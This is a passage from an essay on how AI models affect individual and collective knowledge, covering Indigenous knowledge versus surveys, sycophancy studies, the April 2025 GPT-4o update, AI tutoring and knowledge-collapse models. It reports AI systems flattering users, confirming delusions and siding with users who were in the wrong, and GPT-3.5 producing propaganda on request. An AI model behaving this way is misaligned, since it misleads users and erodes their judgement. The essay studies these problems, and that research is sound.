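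| Cites | The three surveys, the genetic study and the specialists' assessment | The same sources, with the hunters' organisations as experts alongside them |
| Omits | Hunters' sightings as evidence about the total | A single verdict, and any knowledge the community wants to keep private |

These could lead the journalist to write quite different stories. A defender of integrity would say that sightings near towns can't reveal the total, and that outsiders can't check unwritten knowledge. A defender of inclusivity would reply that the first answer treats the survey's weaknesses as minor but ignores the hunters' knowledge because of its weaknesses. The hunters have reason to be suspicious. According to the Government of Canada's *Polar Bear*, the management plan for Nunavut, authorities restricted Inuit hunting in the 1960s and 1970s with little or no consultation.

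Better records would remove part of the conflict. Scientific American's *New Polar Bear Counting Method Creates Confusion* explains that the government began the aerial survey because Inuit doubted earlier findings, and that biologists later used Inuit knowledge to plan the flight lines. Dalhousie University's *How blending Inuit knowledge and western science has helped improve polar bear health* (2022) describes how wildlife boards in Davis Strait, further east, use both Inuit and scientific knowledge to set hunting limits. The Government of Canada's *Inuit polar bear experts share their knowledge in a ground-breaking new study* summarises what Inuit in two communities told researchers, including that local bear numbers had grown for decades and that some hunters had recently seen slightly thinner bears. An assistant can cite a study like that, but the hunters at the 2024 meetings were frustrated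 that so little of this work had been done for their own area.

Knowledge that a community wants to keep to itself is harder to accommodate. Marchal and colleagues suggest that communities should have a say in how AI systems represent and use what they know. If hunters tell a researcher where bears den and ask that the locations not be shared, inclusivity requires the assistant to leave them out. But integrity requires evidence that anyone can inspect, and careful wording won't satisfy both requirements.

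### When groups want opposite things

Everyone in the polar bear dispute wants an accurate count, but disputes over harmful speech are about what an assistant should write at all. In January 2023, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, prompted GPT-3.5 with 100 false narratives, and the model complied with 80 of the prompts. Kay and colleagues discuss one of the requests, which was for propaganda in the voice of the Chinese Communist Party denying allegations about internment camps for Uyghurs.

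A free-speech absolutist might defend the model by arguing that people learn to recognise propaganda by reading it, that teachers need samples, and that a company should not decide what adults may see. Someone who favours limits would say that the text helps to discredit the people who were in the camps. Witnesses who expect disbelief may stop speaking, and then nobody learns what they know. Kay and colleagues, following the philosopher Kristie Dotson, call this silencing testimonial smothering.

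Both sides make claims about knowledge, so telling the developer to serve society's epistemic goals doesn't help. The assistant could offer an annotated analysis of how such propaganda works. Many people would accept that, but the absolutist would rightly point out that the user asked for the propaganda and didn't get it.

### What the Flat Earth user would get

The Flat Earth user wants a thorough, non-judgemental account of the theory as its believers see it. An assistant that put integrity first would describe the theory but follow each claim with the evidence against it, because people copy parts of answers and leave out a correction in the last paragraph. When it explained that believers point to a flat-looking horizon, it would immediately add how high an observer must be to see the curve. It would also refuse to present the shape of the Earth as an open debate.

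The ideal of inclusivity doesn't entitle the Flat Earth theory to more credibility, even though its believers often complain that nobody listens to them. Fricker's injustice depends on prejudice against people's identity, but scientists reject the theory because of the evidence and would reject it whoever proposed it. Under the same ideal, the assistant should still avoid sneering at the user. It should also distinguish the modern theory from older cosmologies that describe a flat or disc-shaped world, which deserve an account in their own terms.

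Neither ideal gives the user the uninterrupted account they wanted. Whether the interruptions are justified depends on the effect on others. One curious person who reads about the theory and tells nobody does almost no harm to others, while someone who wants 50 posts ready to publish may do a good deal. Marchal and colleagues leave open what the assistant should do when the user tells it to stop adding astronomy. This difference in harm suggests that it could stop if the account is for private reading and keep the corrections in anything meant for an audience. Some users will lie about which it is.

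### Does society have goals?

Korinek and Balwit largely concede the objection that "society" doesn't want anything in particular. They accept that no general method turns everyone's preferences into a complete and rational ranking, but argue that society can still have a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of options unranked. An AI system is then socially aligned if it never contradicts the rankings people share.

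In the polar bear example, nearly everyone would prefer either answer in the table to one that invented a survey or misquoted the hunters, but they wouldn't agree on which of the two is better. The partial ranking therefore rules out the worst behaviour but doesn't settle which of the two ideals to follow. Korinek and Balwit add that larger groups tend to agree on less, so an assistant with users worldwide would get the least guidance.

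Korinek and Balwit suggest extending the ranking by accepting near-universal agreement. This carries a risk for small groups. About one in a thousand Canadians lives in Nunavut, so 99 per cent of Canadians could agree on how an assistant should describe polar bears without anyone from Nunavut among them. Korinek and Balwit also mention rights as a way of expressing what a society agrees on. A right of reply for communities that an answer describes would give some protection, but someone would have to decide which communities qualify.

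### Who guards the record?

Marchal and colleagues say that protecting shared knowledge might require centralised moderation, which they admit is fraught. Whoever moderates the record can also falsify it. In Flint, the officials who were wrong about the water would have been the obvious authority on it. Korinek and Balwit describe a similar danger in an operator who sincerely tries to carry out society's wishes. If the operator misjudges those wishes, or if they change, the operator becomes a dictator, especially where no democratic process can correct the mistake.

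Arendt wanted facts protected, but she also wrote that from the viewpoint of politics truth has a "despotic character", because people must accept it and have nothing left to debate. The Hannah Arendt Center (2019) takes her to mean that politics is about opinion and that experts' claims belong outside it. Giving one company the power to end democratic debate would be a poor way to defend it.

The best reply is to spread the power among many independent bodies, because a record that they all keep is hard to falsify. Arendt thought that erasing the invasion of Belgium from the record would take a monopoly of power over the whole civilised world. Marchal and colleagues propose "knowledge sanctuaries", collections of vetted scientific, historical and cultural material that libraries, universities and heritage organisations would maintain. They also propose public logs of the corrections that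 developers make to their models. An assistant could then point to several records and show where they differ.

This doesn't remove the power to choose. A university library might still accept the aerial survey and turn away notes from a hunters' meeting. But an assistant that answers the journalist has to select its sources anyway, and refusing to have a policy only makes the selection harder to see. The objection is a stronger argument against secret or concentrated control than against having standards.

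### Are all claims then equal?

Correcting an unjust lack of credibility means giving people the credibility their evidence deserves, which may be a lot or a little. Flint's residents were excellent witnesses to the colour and smell of their water, but they couldn't measure its lead content by sight. Similarly, the hunters' reports are strong evidence about bears near their camps and weaker evidence about coasts they seldom visit. This answers critics who worry that inclusivity leads to treating every claim as equally well supported, so that if hunters deserve a hearing about bears, Flat Earthers deserve one about astronomy.

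This reply depends on everyone agreeing about what makes evidence strong, but Marchal and colleagues note that standards of evidence and authority vary between cultures. A defender of inclusivity can fairly ask why the hunters' knowledge should be weighed by the survey's standards. Sometimes both sides can accept a test. The hunters doubted the aerial survey, and the genetic study, which tracked individual bears, showed that a count of one area could mislead.

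No such test can establish how many bears are too many. According to Canadian Geographic, Nunavut's 2019 management plan warned that bear numbers in some areas might have exceeded the "co-existence threshold", the number that people can safely live alongside. A biologist in Ottawa and a parent in Arviat could accept the same count and still set that threshold differently. An assistant that reported only the count would leave out what the parent most wanted others to know.

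## Do people want what is epistemically good for them?

If people mostly want accurate answers and real understanding, a developer who follows their preferences will usually serve their long-term good too, and will seldom have to choose between the two. But if people would rather hear that they are right, that choice will matter in nearly every conversation about a quarrel, a pet theory or a half-finished essay. Researchers have recently gathered a good deal of evidence on how often people's preferences conflict with their long-term good.

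### Advice about a quarrel

Early research on sycophancy mostly looked at agreement with users' factual mistakes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies what it calls social sycophancy, in which an AI system approves of the user's actions, views or self-image. An assistant can do this even while disagreeing with the user, as when someone says "I think I did something wrong" and it replies "You did what's right for you".

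Cheng and colleagues first measured how common this is in 11 models. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the community had decided that the poster had. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. The researchers also used 3,027 general requests for advice. Among replies that took a clear position, 39 per cent of those written by humans approved of what the person had done or planned to do, compared with 77 to 94 per cent of those written by the models, according to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Most of each model's replies took no clear position and are left out of these rates. The tests ended in August 2025, so current models may behave differently.

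The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum. One dispute was about a man who announced his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants read a reply that told them either that they were in the wrong or that they weren't. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or neutral, and the second varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it.

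In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat their behaviour either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

Participants in all three experiments then gave ratings from 1 to 7. Willingness to repair the relationship was the average of three items: whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The table shows how many points higher or lower the ratings were with the approving AI than with the disapproving one.

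| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801) | Live chat (800) | Live chat, adjusted for participants' traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 | +1.06 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 | −0.51 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 | +0.38 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 | +0.51 |

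The first three columns come from analyses the researchers registered in advance. The last, from the preprint, adjusts for factors such as age, personality and attitudes to AI, and the results barely change. After the live chat, people whose AI had approved of them rated how right they were at a little over 5 on average, compared with a little over 4 for the others. There was also some sign of an effect on what people wrote. Half of those who had read an approving reply apologised or admitted fault in a message to the other person, compared with 75 per cent of those who had read a disapproving one.

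People therefore had a modest preference for the AI that made them surer of themselves and less inclined to make amends. They rated the quality of its answers 0.46 points higher, or about 9 per cent, which implies that the disapproving AI scored around 5 out of 7. People still thought the disapproving AI's answers were fairly good after it had spent eight rounds telling them they had behaved badly.

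People may also mind disagreement less when it is kindly worded. In the first experiment, the approving reply raised people's wish to return by 0.83 points when both replies sounded neutral but by only about 0.26 when both sounded warm. That difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so it is only a hint.

The choice of comparison is a bigger problem. The live chat compared an AI that always took the user's side with one that always took the other side. It had no neutral version because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Nobody had established who was at fault in these real conflicts, so the disapproving AI presumably blamed some people who had done nothing wrong. Someone who disliked that may have had better judgement than the AI. The imagined disputes avoid this problem because the Reddit community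 had given a verdict on each, but the participants were judging somebody else's behaviour as if it were their own.

In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues also report that participants described the two versions of the AI as "objective", "fair" or free from bias about equally often. Many of those who liked the flattering version apparently thought they were getting an impartial opinion. If so, they wanted honest advice and didn't notice they hadn't received it, which is different from preferring flattery to honesty.

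### Ratings of real conversations

Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during a week in December 2025, for their own reasons rather than as participants in an experiment. To protect users' privacy, a language model read the transcripts and rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user through their beliefs, value judgements or actions, from none to severe.

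Severe potential for distorting someone's view of reality, such as by confirming a delusion about a government plot, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in roughly 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software.

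Some users looked for confirmation of something they already suspected, received it from Claude in emphatic terms, and built further beliefs on it. This caused the distortion more often than Claude inventing facts, which was rarely the cause.

To see whether people liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of over 500,000 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average, whether the risk concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions.

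The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Ratings were again above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, for example by sending a message it had drafted.

That last result is partly due to the method, because the signs of harm included expressions of regret such as "it wasn't me", and people who regret following advice are unlikely to rate it highly. Still, users who realised that an answer had misled them disliked it, while users who had come to believe something false had no reason to complain. If an assistant convinced the Flat Earth user that the theory was true, the user would probably give it a thumbs-up for having taught them something. People who care about truth but can't always recognise it would produce this pattern.

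Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the scores of a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers matched users' apparent preferences. The researchers generated 3,600 conversations, kept the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering replies, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They then used the preference model to select the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger samples of those replies.

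The rate of disempowering replies hardly changed as the preference model chose from larger samples, which suggests that it neither shared users' taste for such replies nor learned to avoid them. It seems a developer can build a training signal that doesn't simply copy what users reward, although this one did little to protect them. The test was artificial, and the model that judged the replies sometimes classified near-identical ones differently.

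### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI gave users' ratings more influence in an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

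Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control, and that the ratings probably made the shift worse. This was the company's own early assessment, and it didn't isolate the effect of the ratings. But it fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer.

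Before the release, the new version did well in automated tests, and a small group of users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares users' reactions to different versions. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' reactions over the testers' unease, and a week after the release it called this the wrong decision.

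This is a less clear case of people choosing something bad for them than it seems. The update drew a public backlash, and OpenAI looked at users' feedback, along with other signals, in the two days before it changed course. Some users evidently didn't want what the A/B test suggested they wanted. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Perhaps people who enjoyed the praise on Friday were tired of it by Sunday, or perhaps the people who complained had never liked it. OpenAI published no figures that would distinguish these explanations, which call for different responses. A developer needs to ask people again later if they tire of praise, or offer them different settings if their preferences simply differ.

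### When students get the answers

Education is a good place to compare what people like with what helps them, because a maths exam has correct answers, whereas it is often impossible to say who was right in a family quarrel. In the best-known experiment, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*) gave some high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised maths, then tested them without it.

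Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 students in Turkey. One group used GPT Base, which worked like an ordinary chatbot and gave answers. Another used GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and offered hints instead. A control group had only their usual resources, such as textbooks. The sessions covered about 15 per cent of the curriculum in each of three grades.

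The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that students who practised with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher than the control group during practice, and those who used GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than the control group. Those who had used GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm.

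These are relative changes, so suppose the control group averaged 30 out of 100 in both practice and the exam. Students with GPT Base would have averaged about 44 in practice and 25 in the exam, and students with GPT Tutor about 68 in practice and about 30 in the exam. A school that looked only at practice scores would have thought both tools were helping students learn, though neither had raised their exam scores.

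The students didn't notice the problem either. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch* reports that how much students thought they had learned differed significantly from how they performed. Some copied answers from GPT Base without understanding them, including wrong ones. Current models make fewer mistakes in school maths, so students would copy fewer wrong answers, but they would still be tempted to copy.

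The result supports the idea that an assistant should help people reason instead of reasoning for them. It is weaker evidence about what students want, because Bastani and colleagues assigned each group its tool, so nobody chose between answers and hints. Students with GPT Tutor also did better in practice than those with the answer-giving version, so even a student who cared only about the practice exercises would have had reason to pick the tutor. The teachers' input may explain part of that advantage, so we can't tell from the experiment how much difference the hints alone made.

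Using AI does not always mean learning less, since the harm came from one way of using it. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* studied AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students in which the AI was not allowed to supply answers and had to focus on strategy and reflection. It concluded that this kind of design can help students manage their own learning.

A smaller piece of evidence bears more directly on what people want. *GenAI-Supported Flipped Learning in Preservice Chemistry Teacher Education* compares trainee teachers who prepared for class with generative AI and trainees who prepared by reading. The AI group ended with a better attitude to learning, but the reading group designed better lessons. The researchers did not assign individuals at random, and they compared AI with reading rather than answers with tutoring. Still, this is another case where asking people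 how they felt about their learning would have misled a developer about how well they were doing.

Our student with the essay could be in the same position. If the assistant writes a good draft, the student may rate it highly and believe that reading it taught them how to build an argument. We could only find out whether it had from a later essay that the student wrote alone. And if the student only wanted the mark, a poor result on that essay wouldn't prove that the rating was a mistake.

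### What a thumbs-up can mean

Inferring what users want from their high ratings is difficult for several reasons. One is that users rate only the answer they received, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different one. Sharma and colleagues say this about their own data. People who discuss a painful break-up, for example, may be grateful for almost any attentive reply. Even if they gave a high rating to an answer that told them what to do, they might have rated one that helped them decide even higher.

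Another problem is that people choose whether to leave a rating. Suppose 1,000 people receive a flattering answer, another 1,000 receive a candid one, and 600 in each group like their answer. If 5 per cent of those who like the flattering answer rate it, but only 2 per cent of those who don't, the developer sees 30 thumbs-up and 8 thumbs-down, or 79 per cent approval. If 3 per cent of everyone who receives the candid answer rates it, the developer sees 18 thumbs-up and 12 thumbs-down, or 60 per cent approval. The flattering answer therefore appears much more popular, even though the same number of people liked each.

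Random assignment deals with both of these problems, so the experiments by Cheng and colleagues are better evidence of a preference than the ratings of Claude. But each participant saw only one version and rated it soon afterwards. Participants might have had different preferences if they had seen two answers side by side, particularly if the second showed how one-sided the first was.

Sharma and colleagues also allow that the high ratings might reflect "a robust human desire to defer", a possibility that critics of sycophancy tend to overlook. Some people may want to be told whether to leave a job or how to word an apology, and may still want this after thinking it over. The researchers don't regard deference as harmful in itself, and people defer to doctors and parents for good reasons. If users want to defer in this way, their high ratings accurately reflect what they want, and any conflict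 with their epistemic good is real.

A thumbs-up for a flattering answer could come from a user who mistook the flattery for an honest opinion, one who enjoyed it but would later wish for something better, or one who wanted reassurance and would still want it later. To help tell these users apart, a researcher could show the user an independent assessment beside the flattering answer, and could ask them months later which kind of answer they would rather have had.

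| Why the user liked the flattering answer | Rating with an independent assessment beside it | Choice months later, knowing the facts |
|---|---|---|
| They took it for an honest opinion | Falls | Candid answer |
| They enjoyed it at the time | Stays high | Candid answer |
| They wanted reassurance, or to let someone else decide | Stays high | Flattering answer |

The evidence fits the first explanation best, though not conclusively. Cheng and colleagues' participants thought the flattering AI was objective, the Turkish students misjudged what they had learned, and Claude's users rated conversations highly when they had adopted false beliefs without noticing. None of these studies has the data for the last column, so we can't tell from them how many people belong in the other two rows.

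### What a decisive study would measure

Sharma and colleagues call for randomised trials, interviews with users, and research that follows people across many conversations. A study that combined these could come close to settling the question. It would need a random sample of ordinary users, including people who never rate responses. Each person would use a flattering assistant for some weeks and a candid one for some weeks, in random order. The candid assistant would have to agree with users when they were right, unlike the disapproving AI in the live chat. For students, one assistant could give answers and the other could give hints.

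Users would say at the start what they wanted from an assistant, then rate its answers as they went. Some months later, the researchers would show them a sample of their own conversations beside the replies the other assistant would have given, along with anything learned since, and ask which replies they would rather have received. Users could then choose which assistant to keep. The researchers would also have to contact people who had stopped using either assistant, since those who stay are likely to be the satisfied ones.

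Later endorsement is an imperfect measure. Months with an agreeable assistant could change what a person values, which is the shifting target Großmann warns about. Letting everyone use both assistants reduces this problem, and their later judgments can also be compared with the wishes they stated at the start. Someone who has come to believe a falsehood may also endorse the conversation that persuaded them, however long the researchers wait. The study should therefore include questions whose answers later become known, such as whether a student passes an unaided exam or a business plan makes money.

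Endorsement should be kept separate from other outcomes. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, which found no discernible long-term benefit to psychological health or well-being. That finding matters, but a person can be glad to have been told an unwelcome truth even if it made them no happier.

Suppose most users rated the flattering assistant higher at the time but chose the candid one in hindsight. Developers would then have good reason to stop using immediate ratings as a guide to what people want. People who think AI should serve users' preferences and people who think it should serve users' long-term good could also agree on candour as a default. If most users still chose flattery when they knew the facts, a developer who gave them candour would be overriding their considered wishes and would need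 to defend that as paternalism.

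## Does serving individuals well produce a well-informed society?

Even if developers gave everyone an assistant whose answers users would still endorse months later, society might not become well informed. Philosophers of science found reasons to doubt that it would long before the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and economists have more recently built models in which better advice for each person leaves the community knowing less. We might expect serving individuals well to be enough, since a society's beliefs are just the beliefs of its members. If it were enough, developers could look after users one at a time, and it would hardly matter whether they judged an assistant at the individual or the societal level.

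### When sensible choices make a poor group

In "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990), Philip Kitcher argued that a scientific community can do better if some members work on theories that look less likely to succeed. Suppose ten laboratories want to develop a vaccine and only one of two approaches can work. On the evidence, approach A has a 70 per cent chance of being right and approach B has a 30 per cent chance. Each lab that works on the right approach has a 50 per cent chance of finding the vaccine. A lab that chooses A therefore has a 35 per cent chance of success, against 15 per cent for B. But if all ten labs choose A, the chance that anyone finds the vaccine is just under 70 per cent. With seven labs on A and three on B, it is about 96 per cent.

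An assistant that told each of the ten labs which approach was more promising would be correct every time, but the world could miss out on a vaccine because no lab tried B. Kitcher's remedy was to rely on scientists' desire for credit. If successful labs share the credit equally, a lab that joins the other nine on A can expect 7 per cent of it, while a lab that tries B alone can expect 15 per cent. Scientists who want credit will therefore spread across both approaches, rather than all choosing A as they would if they simply backed the likeliest theory.

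A similar conflict can arise when researchers share their results. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, simulated a situation like that of clinicians choosing between two drugs. They know that the old drug cures 50 per cent of patients. The new one cures 50.1 per cent, but as far as they know, it might cure only 49.9. In each round, every clinician gives a batch of patients whichever drug seems better, then updates by Bayes's rule on their own results and those of colleagues they are in touch with. Clinicians who go back to the old drug produce no more evidence about the new one.

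Suppose a new drug is better than the old one, and three clinicians each think there is a 55 per cent chance of this. Each tries it on 1,000 patients and, with slightly bad luck, cures 490. A clinician who sees only their own results lowers their estimate to 53 per cent and keeps using the new drug. If they all see all three sets of results, they lower their estimates to 49 per cent and go back to the old drug. Nobody tests the new drug again, so they never discover that it is better, although each of them reasoned correctly from the evidence.

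In Zollman's simulations, groups arranged in a circle, where each member saw only two neighbours' results, settled on the better drug more often than groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results. But the circles took longer to decide.

In "The Independence Thesis", Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) named the general claim that rational individuals can form an irrational group, and irrational individuals a rational one. They defined several standards of rationality for individuals and groups in a formal model of inquiry, and proved that either can meet its own standard while the other fails. A clinician who stubbornly kept testing the new drug, for example, might be unreasonable but save the group from its mistake.

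*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested how often this happens by rerunning the simulations with cure rates for the better drug from 50.1 to 70 per cent, batches of 1 to 6,000 patients, and groups of 4 to 100 researchers. Limited communication helped only when learning was especially hard, with few researchers, small batches and drugs that were nearly equally effective. In easier cases it only slowed learning.

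This is because the strength of the evidence depends on how much better the new drug is. If it cures 50.1 per cent of patients, a typical batch of 1,000 multiplies the odds that it is better by only about 1.008, so a run of bad luck can easily outweigh that batch. If it cures 55 per cent and the alternative was that it cures 45, a typical batch multiplies the odds by about 500 million. In an earlier version of their paper, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) called reducing communication a "robustly poor recommendation".

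These models show that a group can go wrong even if each member gets the best available evidence and uses it well, so serving individuals well doesn't guarantee a well-informed society. How much the two differ depends on the circumstances. The models still give an assistant no good reason to hide results from clinicians.

### Learning that helps other people

Zollman's clinicians keep producing evidence as long as they use the new drug. But good advice may give people less reason to find things out for themselves. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) study this possibility in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, using a mathematical model of agentic AI. They use the term for AI that gives people recommendations for their own situation or acts on those recommendations.

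The model separates general knowledge, which is useful to a whole community, from context-specific knowledge, which concerns one person's circumstances. Potato farmers deciding whether to spray against blight, for example, need to know how this year's strains spread, which is general, and how damp their own field is, which is specific. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. Knowing that the field is damp doesn't help a farmer who doesn't know how damp affects blight.

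A farmer who inspects the field and tries out sprays gains both specific and general knowledge. Most of the benefit to the farmer comes from the specific knowledge, but some of the general knowledge reaches the neighbours and the next generation. This is a learning externality, a benefit to others for which the learner gets no reward. A student drafting an essay can also produce one by finding an argument that nobody else in the class had thought of and raising it in a seminar.

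Formally, each person makes two estimates, one about the general state of the world and one about their own situation, and an estimate counts as right if it falls within one unit of the truth. Precision measures how reliable an estimate is (it is one divided by the variance). With precision τ, the chance of being right is

G(τ) = 2Φ(√τ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. A precision of 1 gives a 68 per cent chance, and a precision of 4 gives 95 per cent.

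Let X be the precision of the community's general knowledge. A person's precision about their own situation is

Y = σ⁻² + λI·e + τA

which adds up what they knew at the start (σ⁻²), what they learn through effort e (at a rate of λI), and what the AI tells them (τA). Their expected payoff, apart from a constant, is

ΔG·G(X) + ΔX·G(X)·G(Y) − e^α/α

Here ΔG is the value of being right about the general question alone, and ΔX is the extra value of being right about both. The last term is the disutility of effort, and α > 1 determines how fast it grows.

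People increase their effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains them:

ΔX·G(X)·λI·g(Y) = e^(α−1)

where g is the slope of G. If the community knows more, G(X) is higher and effort pays better. If the AI is more precise, Y is higher, the slope is flatter and effort pays less. General knowledge therefore encourages learning, while personalised advice discourages it.

The community's knowledge then changes according to

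1/X′ = 1/(X + λG·I·e) + Σ²

where X′ is the precision that the next generation inherits. Effort adds to the stock at a rate that depends on the number of people who share what they learn (I) and how much general knowledge each unit of effort yields (λG). The term Σ² represents change in the world, such as new strains of blight, which makes old knowledge less reliable. If people stop learning, the stock runs down even though nobody forgets anything. Each farmer's own contribution is too small to make a difference, so none of them takes this equation into account.

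### What better advice does to effort

For one period of the model, set α = 2 and ΔX = λI = σ⁻² = 1, and suppose the community has a 90 per cent chance of being right about the general question, so G(X) = 0.9. The condition for effort becomes

0.9 × g(1 + e + τA) = e

Without AI, the solution is effort e ≈ 0.18, and the user has about a 72 per cent chance of being right about their own situation. With an AI of precision 3, that chance rises to about 96 per cent, while the user's effort to learn falls by nearly nine-tenths, to about 0.02. The user is better off, with a payoff of 0.86 instead of 0.63.

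This is crowding out, not collapse. With these values the community's knowledge would shrink but never disappear. To see how far it would shrink, we need two more numbers, so suppose that λG·I is 10 and Σ² is 0.1. If the AI's precision stays fixed for many generations, the community settles at these levels:

| AI precision | Effort | Right about the general question | Right about their own situation | Payoff |
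|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 94% | 72% | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 75% | 96% | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.0005 | 37% | over 99% | 0.37 |

At precision 3, people are still better off than they were without AI, but they have lost most of the initial gain. At precision 8, the AI is almost always right about each farmer's field, but so few farmers understand blight that the advice is of little use. Every generation was right to accept the AI's help, given what it had inherited, yet the later ones would have been better off if nobody had used it. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, long-run welfare peaks at some finite level of accuracy, which can be zero, and falls beyond it.

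Collapse is the more extreme case in which general knowledge drifts all the way to zero. Zero is a stable resting point only if α is below 1.25, which means that people cut their effort very sharply when it pays less. (At α = 1.25, a 1 per cent fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by about 4 per cent. At α = 2, it reduces effort by about 1 per cent.)

The threshold comes from comparing two rates. When X is close to zero, the effort needed to maintain it shrinks in proportion to X², while the effort people choose shrinks in proportion to X^(1/(2(α−1))). If the stock halves, maintaining what remains takes a quarter of the previous effort. People still supply 71 per cent of their previous effort if α is 2, so knowledge recovers, but only 18 per cent if α is 1.2, so it keeps falling.

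Even with α below 1.25, a community keeps most of its knowledge if it starts with enough and the AI is not too accurate. Its knowledge declines to zero if it starts below a tipping point or if the AI exceeds a critical accuracy. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a policy of withholding AI recommendations until knowledge recovers, then permanently adding enough noise to keep the recommendations' accuracy at the best level. They also find that larger communities for sharing knowledge always help. For very large communities, however, the critical accuracy grows only with the logarithm of community size, so each further gain requires a much bigger community.

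### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, is a good place to look for this effect. When a programmer asks about a bug there, the answer stays online for everyone who meets the same bug later. If the programmer asks a chatbot instead, nobody else sees the answer. Similarly, a good refutation of the Flat Earth user's claims may reach thousands of readers on a public forum, but an assistant's reply reaches only that user.

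*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) cites a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found that the number of questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar platforms and to places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. The decline has continued since.

The lost quarter of the questions were probably not all repeats that the site had already answered, so the loss may matter. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in the quality of posts, as measured by other users' votes, and experienced programmers cut back about as much as newcomers. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study by Lyu and colleagues that found a similar decline on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote less on subjects for which ChatGPT is a good substitute.

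These studies show that people are contributing less to two public resources, but not that the public knows less. Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may now do the same reasoning in private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't count it. The knowledge has only moved if a company publishes what it learns, but if the company keeps it private, its staff may be as capable as ever while everyone else loses access. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the economists' own research centre, the MIT Stone Center, calls the evidence "suggestive", which seems fair.

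The evidence about effort is less direct. In the Turkish maths experiment, students who got answers from GPT-4 later did worse without it, which fits the idea that convenient help displaces learning. The experiment doesn't show whether anyone else lost knowledge as a result.

### How likely is collapse?

Kallel and El Louadi object that nobody has measured how sharply people reduce their effort when AI improves, although collapse depends on it. The response probably varies a good deal between fields. Doctors and lawyers can't easily stop learning, because they have to train for years and are liable for their mistakes, whereas someone choosing a phone contract can stop whenever they like. The model gives everyone the same α, so we couldn't use even a good estimate for one profession to judge whether society as a whole is at risk.

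People also differ within a profession. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticises the model for treating each generation as a set of identical people who learn only for their own immediate benefit. She compares the people it leaves out to grandmothers, who in human evolution helped their families survive after their own childbearing years. A senior doctor who writes textbooks and supervises trainees does so mainly to produce general knowledge, and still has reason to do so when an AI advises people about their own cases.

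AI can also add to general knowledge, although the basic model assumes that it doesn't. For example, AlphaFold's predicted protein structures are available to any biologist. Kallel and El Louadi add that an assistant could help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, so that less effort produces more public knowledge.

Either source can greatly change the result. In the farmers example with an AI of precision 8, experts or AI research might add 0.5 to the precision of general knowledge in every generation, however little effort other people make. This is about a quarter of what the farmers contributed before AI. Their chance of being right about the general question then rises from 37 to 84 per cent, and their payoff rises from 0.37 to 0.84. With the same contribution but no AI, the payoff would be 0.67, so the AI is now a large benefit, whereas it did great harm in the first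 version of the example.

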